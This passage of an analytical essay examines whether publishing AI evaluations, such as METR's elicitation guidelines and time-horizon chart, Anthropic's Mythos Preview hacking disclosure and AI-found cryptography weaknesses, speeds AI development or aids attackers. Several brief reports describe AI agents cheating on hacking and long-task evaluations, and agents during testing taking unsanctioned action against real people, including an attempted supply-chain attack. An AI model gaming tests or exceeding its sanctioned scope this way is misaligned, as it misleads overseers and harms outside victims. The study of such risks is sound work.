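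The guidelines are the most obviously useful part for someone selling an agent. METR tells evaluators to run the agent on practice tasks, fix the most important causes of failure and run it again, stopping once they have dealt with the top five and only new kinds of failure remain. Product teams improve agents in much the same way. METR also lists common failures that should be easy to fix, such as waiting for a confirmation that nobody will send, doing part of a job and suggesting that someone else finish it, or fetching web pages with a crude command when a proper browser is available. Some fixes are as simple as putting the date and an explanation of the tools in the prompt, or telling the model how much of its budget is left and reminding it to check its answer.

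The tasks also let a developer tell whether a new version of an agent handles harder work than the last, because each has an estimate of how long a human would need. Some take an experienced person up to a week. METR acknowledges that the tasks are not closely tied to particular threats and measure something more like the ability to do professional engineering and research without supervision. A company selling an AI engineer wants to improve the same ability. A test of a narrower threat, such as hiding from a server's administrator, would be less useful to such a company.

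A leading AI company would gain little from METR's release. METR supplied some baseline agents but expected AI companies to have "significantly better agents", with better browsing, more computation for each decision and better ways of handling long tasks. A small startup might save some weeks of trial and error, since METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this level of elicitation within a month. The research on elicitation could also encourage a startup to invest in this work, because it gives a rough idea of how much improvement to expect.

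### The elicitation dilemma

In a 2025 discussion under the essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one critic argued that METR's elicitation does harm whether or not it works. If METR fails to bring out what models can do, it creates false confidence, and if it succeeds, it is doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". The critic said the same of AI Village, a project in which AI agents work on open-ended goals in public view. As evidence, the critic claimed that the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code do much better than the bare models mainly because of their scaffolding. METR doesn't build coding agents as a business, so it could easily fall behind the companies that do.

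Outsiders do sometimes get better results from a model than its evaluators did. One task in ARC Evals' August 2023 report was to count the dogs in an image on a server. A commenter on *ARC Evals new report*, surprised that GPT-4 had failed, tried the task in ordinary ChatGPT with no scaffold, passing back only the error messages. The model wrote a script and gave reasonable results. This was a single informal attempt with a person in the loop, and OpenAI may have improved the model since then. But it suggests that ARC had underestimated GPT-4 on this task, and that publishing a failure leads outsiders to try to do better.

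Other participants in the 2025 discussion doubted that scaffolds mattered so much. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with little more than the ability to run commands, and 74% with a better set-up. These participants also argued that AI companies' training improved agents far more than METR's elicitation did. METR had worked hard to raise scores on its own tasks and had beaten many commercial scaffolds of the time, partly because those scaffolds did worse on such tasks than very basic scaffolds did. But the gain was small compared with the gain from waiting six months for the companies to train their models better.

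Even if that reply is right, part of the criticism holds, because METR had outdone commercial products for a while and anyone who copied its agent would have had a head start. The reply is still persuasive for coding, where companies earn a great deal from each improvement and have good reason to find it quickly. It is weaker for abilities that few people will pay for, such as copying a model onto a stolen server or planning an attack with a pathogen. In those areas, an evaluator might be the first to put serious effort into elicitation, and publishing a technique could put readers well ahead of where they would have been without it.

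An evaluator can also avoid the dilemma by trying as hard as possible to elicit a model's capabilities and keeping the method private, though this makes outside checking harder. Another option is METR's rule that a run can count as a success if only an easily fixed mistake spoiled it. This lets evaluators estimate what a better agent could do without building one. The estimate could be too high or too low, because someone has to judge which mistakes are easy to fix.

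### What would show that an evaluation caused a product

A founder's statement from the time is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the product would otherwise have come later or not at all. Showing that requires knowing what the founder was already planning and how close other people were to building something similar. Dated notes, early code or an investor pitch from before the evaluation came out could establish the founder's plans. The case for acceleration would be strong if the founder switched from other work within days of reading the result and nobody else released anything similar for a year. AutoGPT meets the first condition reasonably well, but BabyAGI appeared within two weeks.

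Copied methods can leave more specific traces. A product might reuse the wording of an evaluator's prompt, an unusual set of commands, or a bug. AutoGPT's code has been on GitHub since March 2023, so anyone can compare its early versions with the footnote about ARC's agent. However, a loop that runs code and delegates tasks is too generic to be strong evidence of copying. If a company trained its model on METR's tasks, the model might repeat published solutions word for word, or do much better on those tasks than on others of similar difficulty. METR asks evaluators to look for both signs, because training on the tasks would make test scores misleading.

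The most informative evidence would come from comparing many evaluations that found a similar jump in ability. Researchers could record how long after each evaluation a product with the same ability appeared, then compare the evaluations published with working methods to those that gave only a score. If products appeared sooner when the methods were public, and the models were equally accessible, the difference would roughly measure how much the published methods sped up those products. Researchers would learn little about the effect of the news itself, since both groups of evaluations would have announced a result.

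## A safety measurement used by investors and AI companies

A published score can encourage AI development even if nobody copies the test behind it. The best-documented example is METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of tasks AI agents can complete against each model's release date. METR wanted to help people forecast and prepare for powerful autonomous AI. Within a year, a leading venture capital firm was using the chart to tell founders to build more ambitious agents.

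### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success at each task length. A simple way to write such a curve is

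P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, it has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one.

The name misleads some readers. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, and an agent usually finishes such a task several times faster. The agent also can't do everything a professional does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, and its human testers start them with little context, as a new hire would.

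In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader at the time, had reached 59 minutes. If the trend continued until the end of the decade, agents could carry out month-long projects on their own. METR (2026) revised the chart the following January with a larger set of tasks, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

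By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the number literally. Since May 2026 METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating also distorts the highest measurements. METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

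On November 20, 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. However, most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on a task is expensive.

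### A curve to bet on

In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia published *2026*, an essay announcing that artificial general intelligence had arrived. They called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR as the organisation tracking it. They thought that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. Assuming that this time would keep doubling every seven months, they predicted that agents would handle a day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

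A century of full-time work is about 200,000 hours. That is more than 12,000 times the task length at which METR, a few months later, stopped trusting its own measurements. Sequoia acknowledged that agents still made mistakes but didn't mention the dangers METR was trying to anticipate. It told founders that the ambitious version of their plans was now realistic. Several people from AI companies had reviewed Sequoia's drafts, as had Harrison Chase, the creator of LangChain.

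The press also covered the chart. Kevin Roose wrote in *The New York Times* that techno-optimists had seized on it to claim that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety saw it as a warning. In *The Atlantic*, Rogé Karma discussed it as evidence that the AI boom might not be a bubble, a question that matters to investors in AI companies.

These examples show people using the chart to justify investment, but it is harder to tell whether the chart caused any. Sequoia would very likely have been investing in agents in 2026 whatever METR had published. Its argument would hold without the paragraph on METR, because it rests mainly on Claude Code and other coding agents, which Grady and Huang thought had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks. They also listed products already on sale, including XBOW's automated penetration testing. The firm's essay from the previous year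 had already identified reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the most important new frontier in AI.

An effect is more likely among the essay's readers. An investor who has never used a coding agent can't easily judge a demonstration, but can understand a line that doubles every seven months and show it to a committee. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay from December 2025, reports a suspicion, based on "many anecdotes", that the chart had influenced significant investment decisions. The critic admitted never having been in a boardroom where this happened. Nobody has yet identified an investment that would not have happened without the chart.

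### Training for the test

A company that wants a higher score can train its models on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* explains how easy this would have been in 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours. Only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, so one or two extra successes would have noticeably lengthened a model's horizon. METR had published descriptions of the tasks it drew on, and most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning projects. A company could have written similar exercises or ordered them from a data vendor.

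Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how sensitive the estimate was to a few tasks. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was just under an hour. The data included only six tasks that take two to four hours, and the model failed all of them, which lowered the whole curve. Most of the six were security contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model to hack.

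The critic objected that METR measured exactly what the companies were already working on, so progress elsewhere might be slower. The critic did not accuse anyone of cheating; companies had their own reasons to improve at these tasks, and OpenAI had openly targeted such skills in its Codex models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the objection some support. It found that progress had sped up on METR's measure and on two others that concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies had not focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before progress sped up on the other measures, so it could have missed a speed-up on WeirdML.

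METR staff accepted part of the criticism. One of the researchers behind the original chart replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrated it. Another, also speaking personally, denied that the choice of curve had produced the exponential trend and showed that a different curve gave a similar one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, similarly found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

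A company could raise its score by training a model narrowly for the test. If the model memorises a type of security puzzle and improves at nothing else, dangerous capabilities arrive no sooner, but the chart becomes less accurate and investors who believe it may spend too much. Raising the score by building agents that can pursue a goal for longer without supervision would do more harm, because that is the ability METR worries about and many of its tasks also resemble AI research.

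The unit of measurement may matter as much as the tasks. A commenter on the December essay pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and OpenAI's earlier o3 model about 66%. Measured by time horizon, however, Opus 4.5 was about twice as capable as GPT-5 and three times as capable as o3. A chart of plain scores would have shown a gain of only about ten percentage points after a year of enormous spending. Converting the scores to time horizons turned these modest-looking gains into a curve that could excite investors, though METR had good evidence for the conversion, because tasks that take people longer are harder for models.

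### Whether the trend sets the pace

A shared forecast could speed up a whole industry even if nobody trains for the test. Moore's law is the usual comparison. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the law's name, said in 1992 that the curve was about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe", though it looked like a physical law. Moore said in 2000 that it had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies accepted the rate as normal and believed they would fall behind if they moved more slowly, so "everybody invests to move at least as fast as that curve suggests".

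The forecast also helped the chip industry plan. Manufacturers knew roughly how small the next generation's components had to be, and their suppliers could have machines and materials ready for the same date. A METR researcher, speaking personally, thought this was probably how Moore's law had sped up progress, and that time horizons would be much harder to use this way. No AI company knows which change in training will turn a 12-hour horizon into a 24-hour one. METR's numbers also come too late to plan around, since an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models.

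The fear of falling behind, which Moore described, can speed up AI development even without a technical plan. If investors expect agents to improve tenfold in a year, a company that manages only a threefold improvement may struggle to raise money, and its managers may take more risks to keep up. Nobody has measured this effect for the time-horizon chart. But companies choose how much computing power to buy, and they buy more when they expect it to be profitable, so one commenter was too quick to dismiss the effect on the grounds that such trends follow from computing power and data, like laws of physics, and don't depend on anyone's will.

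The timing is better evidence against a large effect so far. The trend did get steeper, but Epoch AI traces the change to the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024, whose trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models. The acceleration began before METR published the chart in March 2025, and METR's own analysis already showed faster progress over 2024 and early 2025. The chart may still have helped to sustain investment afterwards. The doubling time has shortened again since, though the new tasks make the latest figure hard to compare with the old one.

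### Who benefits from the chart

In July 2026 a contributor who had written one of METR's tasks argued publicly that the chart probably did more harm than good. The contributor judged the chart by whose decisions it informed. Safety researchers used it to plan their work, and governments seemed to learn from it. But its most prominent uses, in Sequoia's essay and in the press, did not emphasise safety more than other writing about advanced AI. Automating work enriches AI companies, their suppliers and their investors, while everyone else bears the risk of catastrophe and lost jobs. If the chart mostly helps those who profit, the contributor reasoned, it strengthens the people who want AI development to go faster.

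The contributor, who was now less proud of having helped, objected to only some of METR's work. Developers who try to score well on a test of how easily people can monitor a model make AI safer, whereas a general measure of ability implies only that more ability is better. The contributor's best counterargument was that governments are probably more in line with their citizens' interests than companies are, so the benefit of informing governments could outweigh the harm.

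In another discussion, the METR researcher who doubted the comparison with chips gave nearly the opposite account of who needed the information. The researcher said AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and were openly aiming for it, while the public didn't believe it could happen soon. Publishing the trend would therefore inform voters much more than companies. The researcher accepted that the chart would create some hype however METR presented it, but considered its overall effect very positive.

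An employee of a leading AI company took part in the same discussion and denied that the chart guided the company's priorities. The employee said the company cared about long tasks and automating AI research, and had said so openly, but that METR's measure had "nothing to do with it". The employee also argued that ordinary customers choosing between two chatbots don't know or care about benchmark results. This account is plausible, though an employee would have reason to give it whether or not it was true. It also leaves out investors and large business customers, who are more likely to compare scores.

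The contributor and the researcher disagree mainly about what the public already knows. The contributor thought that people who use AI every day have a good sense of its abilities, though one that is about six months out of date. But if using the products is enough, investors can learn from them too, and the chart should have little effect on either group. For the chart to do harm, investors must learn something from it that they can't find out by trying the models. This is most likely the rate of improvement, which is hard to see from any one product. Voters can't see it that way either, so the chart should inform both groups. It then does net harm only if investors act on it more than governments and voters do. They probably do in the short run, because a fund can invest within weeks, while passing a law takes years.

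### The signs METR's researcher listed

The researcher also described what we would see if the chart's main effect were to drive investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents. Businesses would choose AI suppliers by time horizon. Companies' plans, leaked or public, would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

No request of the first kind has become public, but that is weak evidence that none was made, because companies would have no reason to announce one. The evidence against the second sign is stronger. On its time-horizon page, METR lists GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models for which it has no figure. Customers who relied on the measure could not have compared some of the newest products, and METR has apparently felt little pressure to fill the gaps.

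Something close to the third sign has appeared. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company set a goal in autumn 2025 of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and met it. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This plan is public, has a deadline, and describes ability partly by how long a task would take a person.

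In November OpenAI also sorted its agents' results by how long the work would take a person. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Google has begun to publish similar data.

METR may not have inspired OpenAI's goal, even though the goal resembles METR's measure. OpenAI set no target on METR's chart and judged its success by its own measurements. METR acknowledged that the researcher Richard Ngo had earlier proposed classifying AI systems by how long the tasks they can do take humans, and managers have long estimated jobs in hours and days. METR's chart probably helped make human time the standard unit, but OpenAI's reasons for wanting to automate its research have little to do with how anyone measures it.

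The companies' own figures are also much lower than the chart's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the investor Ramez Naam compared them with extrapolations of METR's data, using a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which was about nine minutes. Real work is messier than a test that is scored automatically. Naam used extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but so had Sequoia. The companies' data gives investors a reason to expect less than the chart suggests.

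METR's November update may have a similar effect. It includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new evaluation for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result could restrain investors who had expected AI to take over research soon. Companies also learn from it which weakness to work on next, though OpenAI had published much the same finding about its own models two days earlier.

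## Announcing a capability while withholding the means: hacking and cryptography in 2026

Most of the agents on METR's chart were already on sale, so anyone who doubted a score could try the model. But twice in 2026, AI companies announced abilities that outsiders could not test. In April, Anthropic described a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and kept it off the market. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, but did not say which cryptography. In Bostrom's terms, the companies accepted an idea hazard and tried to avoid a data hazard.

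### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, saying the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

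Anthropic gave technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the description of the flaw. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the description, but once Anthropic releases it, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the description in April.

Anthropic also withheld the model, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic still published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. This was its first model card for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

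In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete attack. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the release.

Anthropic made the announcement partly to raise awareness. It predicted that other models would soon have the same abilities, perhaps in the hands of people who would not use them safely, and it called on AI companies, software makers and governments to act before then. Its *Project Glasswing* page describes the project as giving defenders a head start. The project's partners could have started work in secret, but everyone else needed to hear about the threat to have a reason to hurry.

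### Whether the announcement spurred OpenAI

Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, and test results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support that report. If it is right, OpenAI can't have got the idea from Anthropic's announcement.

AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to conquer and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. Around the end of April, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. It also succeeded three times out of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

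Three or four weeks is too short to plan, train and test a leading model. OpenAI could have used the time for final adjustments, and those can matter, since a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts. But OpenAI must have built most of GPT-5.5's ability before April 7.

The two companies were more likely benefiting from the same general progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on hacking tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models then beat that trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether their results marked a new, faster trend.

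Anthropic's example may have had more effect on how its rivals release such models, though the timing is harder to establish. OpenAI later strengthened the safeguards on its Astra model. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to strengthen safeguards, since it was selling an increasingly dangerous product. Anthropic meanwhile loosened its restrictions in October, letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including a successor called Mythos 5.1.

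### How much public models could reproduce

Researchers without access to Mythos Preview could still find out how much of its work other models could do, which depended on the task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UC Today pointed out that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. It did better in long attacks, completing an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

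By June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had separately tested GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. They found it on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and remove its safety controls.

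Exploiting a flaw proved much harder for open models than finding one. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, scored 32%. Kimi K3 did not turn any of the 41 flaws into an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20.

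So the ability open models could not reproduce by July was the one that had most worried Cheng and colleagues. A company outside Anthropic's project could have used a public model to look for flaws in its own software. A criminal could have used one to look for the same flaws, but would have had more trouble exploiting them.

GLM-5.2 may also show how these abilities spread. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a practice known as distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If Graphistry is right, Z.ai learned from models that were on sale. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so announcing Mythos Preview but withholding it at least made this shortcut harder.

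### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI on The Last Ones lasted less than a month. Its private lead could have been longer or shorter, because neither company has said when its model first had this capability. Partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best of them trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At the same lag, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of extrapolation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps.

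Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. TechInformed reports that the company later released the weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, but it completed an average of only 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6, which AISI had never seen finish. By that average, Kimi K3 was about five months behind Anthropic's public models and had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

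Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate well. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The success counts alone can't show that Kimi K3 was worse than the first version of Mythos Preview, though the average number of steps suggests that it was. The ExploitBench results give stronger evidence of a gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models.

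By then The Last Ones no longer separated the leading models well. Four publicly released closed models had finished it, one of them in seven of ten attempts. The network was also easier than most real targets because it had no defenders or defensive software, the model started with access to it, and its designers had left a way through.

AISI then built harder networks with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way through. On December 1 AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, there were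 still no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, Zero Energy was a much harder target than the one Mythos Preview had beaten less than eight months earlier.

Anthropic had correctly warned that such abilities would soon spread. Its partners had a few weeks before a rival matched the first public result, and at least three months before any open model came close. That is enough time to fix many known flaws, but probably not enough for every hospital and small business to install the patches.

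### What attackers gained

Criminals who read the April announcement learned that a model could do the work, but they could not buy it. They could try to gain access to it some other way, wait for an equivalent, or settle for what was already on sale.

There were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Such access matters more than news of the model's capability, because it provides the skill as well as the idea. Any that occurred was a failure of the limited release, but it shows only interest unless the intruders then used the model to break into something.

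That distinction applies to attackers' reactions generally. New interest would show up as questions on criminal forums, stolen accounts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, while new success would mean break-ins that the same people could not have managed before. Interest can rise a lot without success, as al-Qaeda's germ-weapons programme showed. A rise in break-ins after April would also be hard to attribute to the announcement, because models on sale were improving at the same time and every patch that Anthropic's partners released gave attackers a clue to the flaw it fixed.

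There is firmer evidence of what attackers could do than of what they did. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though the cheapest model was also the weakest. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests of the Chinese models, and developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a criminal with access to a small, poorly defended network could privately run a model that would occasionally take over the rest of the network.

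He would have had that opportunity even if Anthropic had said nothing in April, because Moonshot chose to release the model. But the announcement may have persuaded him that hacking with AI was worth trying. AISI's results also create an attention hazard, because naming the open model that is best at hacking tells criminals which one to download as well as defenders which one to prepare for.

Testing has also led to harm more directly. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its October follow-up examined why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests.

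### Whether the warning was marketing

Sceptics regarded the April announcement as marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is effective advertising, and Anthropic had already set the price its partners would pay once their free credits ran out. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes the disagreement and says the only thing it made clear was that governments wanted independent verification. AISI could provide this because it had been giving models the same hacking tests since 2023.

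AISI's results supported the main claim. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, and it was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a whole network. But AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do.

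The December result confirmed the warning that AI was about to get much better at hacking. Mythos Preview itself now looks less special, because OpenAI matched its first result within weeks, which showed that Anthropic was not the only company able to build such a model.

Even an honest warning about a dangerous capability can advertise the company that issues it. If investors are impressed and put more money into the company, AI development speeds up, whether or not the company intended that. The limited release doesn't prevent this and may strengthen the effect by making the model seem more valuable.

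### Weaknesses that nobody would name

The other case concerns public-key encryption, which protects messages and web browsing and relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the US government that they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than they had expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations started in the summer and stayed secret for months.

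Several easily confused announcements then came out within a week. On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. On December 2 three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

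The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration requested a pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On December 8 the NSA responded that it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

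In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

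### What an outsider learns from a bare announcement

The possibility that AI might break encryption was already public in September, when Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might do it. In December, outsiders learned that this line of research had produced a result.

For someone thinking of repeating the work, the chance of success is the chance that a weakness exists multiplied by the chance of finding it if it does. Suppose a foreign laboratory had put these at 20% and 50%, for a 10% chance overall. A credible announcement raises the first number to nearly 100%, and so the overall chance to about 50%, even if it reveals none of the mathematics. The news that two companies had succeeded separately should raise the second number too, because it suggests that the discovery didn't depend on one brilliant researcher or one unusual model.

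The companies also narrowed the search a little by ruling out the post-quantum standards and saying that the problem was in the mathematics, not the programming. They withheld the dates, which would have shown how quickly the weaknesses were found and helped a rival estimate the effort needed to find them.

Finding such a weakness probably takes a very capable model, expert mathematicians and a great deal of computing power, so the announcement gave ordinary criminals nothing they could use. The main danger comes from a handful of governments and leading AI laboratories, which have the skill to find such a weakness and may have lacked only the confidence that they could. The announcement also gives governments more reason to record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method.

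Defenders can do a lot with the announcement alone in this case. They don't need to know which algorithm is weak, because the remedy for all the affected systems is to switch to post-quantum cryptography. A developer, however, can't repair a software flaw without learning what it is. Withholding the details therefore hinders defenders less in cryptography than it would have hindered the developers whose software Mythos Preview had searched.

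Withholding the means still does some harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation in the absence of details. People feared that two of the most common kinds of encryption were already broken and that banks had days or weeks left. Without knowing which standards are weak, or how weak, a bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

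The suspicion that the joint statement is marketing is harder to test than it was with Mythos Preview, because the statement offers no evidence that outsiders can check. AISI could test Mythos Preview, and the hashes will let anyone check Anthropic's other claims later. But the companies played the danger down, while the NSA's own notice was more alarming, and a firm that wanted to impress customers would have had little reason to do that. The companies are also bringing forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for publicity.

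Outsiders may have learned more from the reported request for a pause than from the companies' careful wording. A foreign government that reads there is no immediate threat might relax. But if it also reads that America's code-breaking agency tried to stop the research, it has good reason to think the research is valuable.

### Careful disclosure or slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for laying foundations of modern cryptography, argued that how to disclose a weakness and whether to slow research are separate questions (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supported careful disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to repair a system, but she opposed slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have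 tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American laboratories stop looking for weaknesses, an adversary may find one first and keep it secret.

The arguments have to be judged on their merits rather than on reputation, because the people and organizations involved have interests of their own. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her in their statement, have an interest in avoiding restrictions. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might want to keep such discoveries to itself.

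The separate discoveries are good evidence for her view. If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could too, even if the first two paused.

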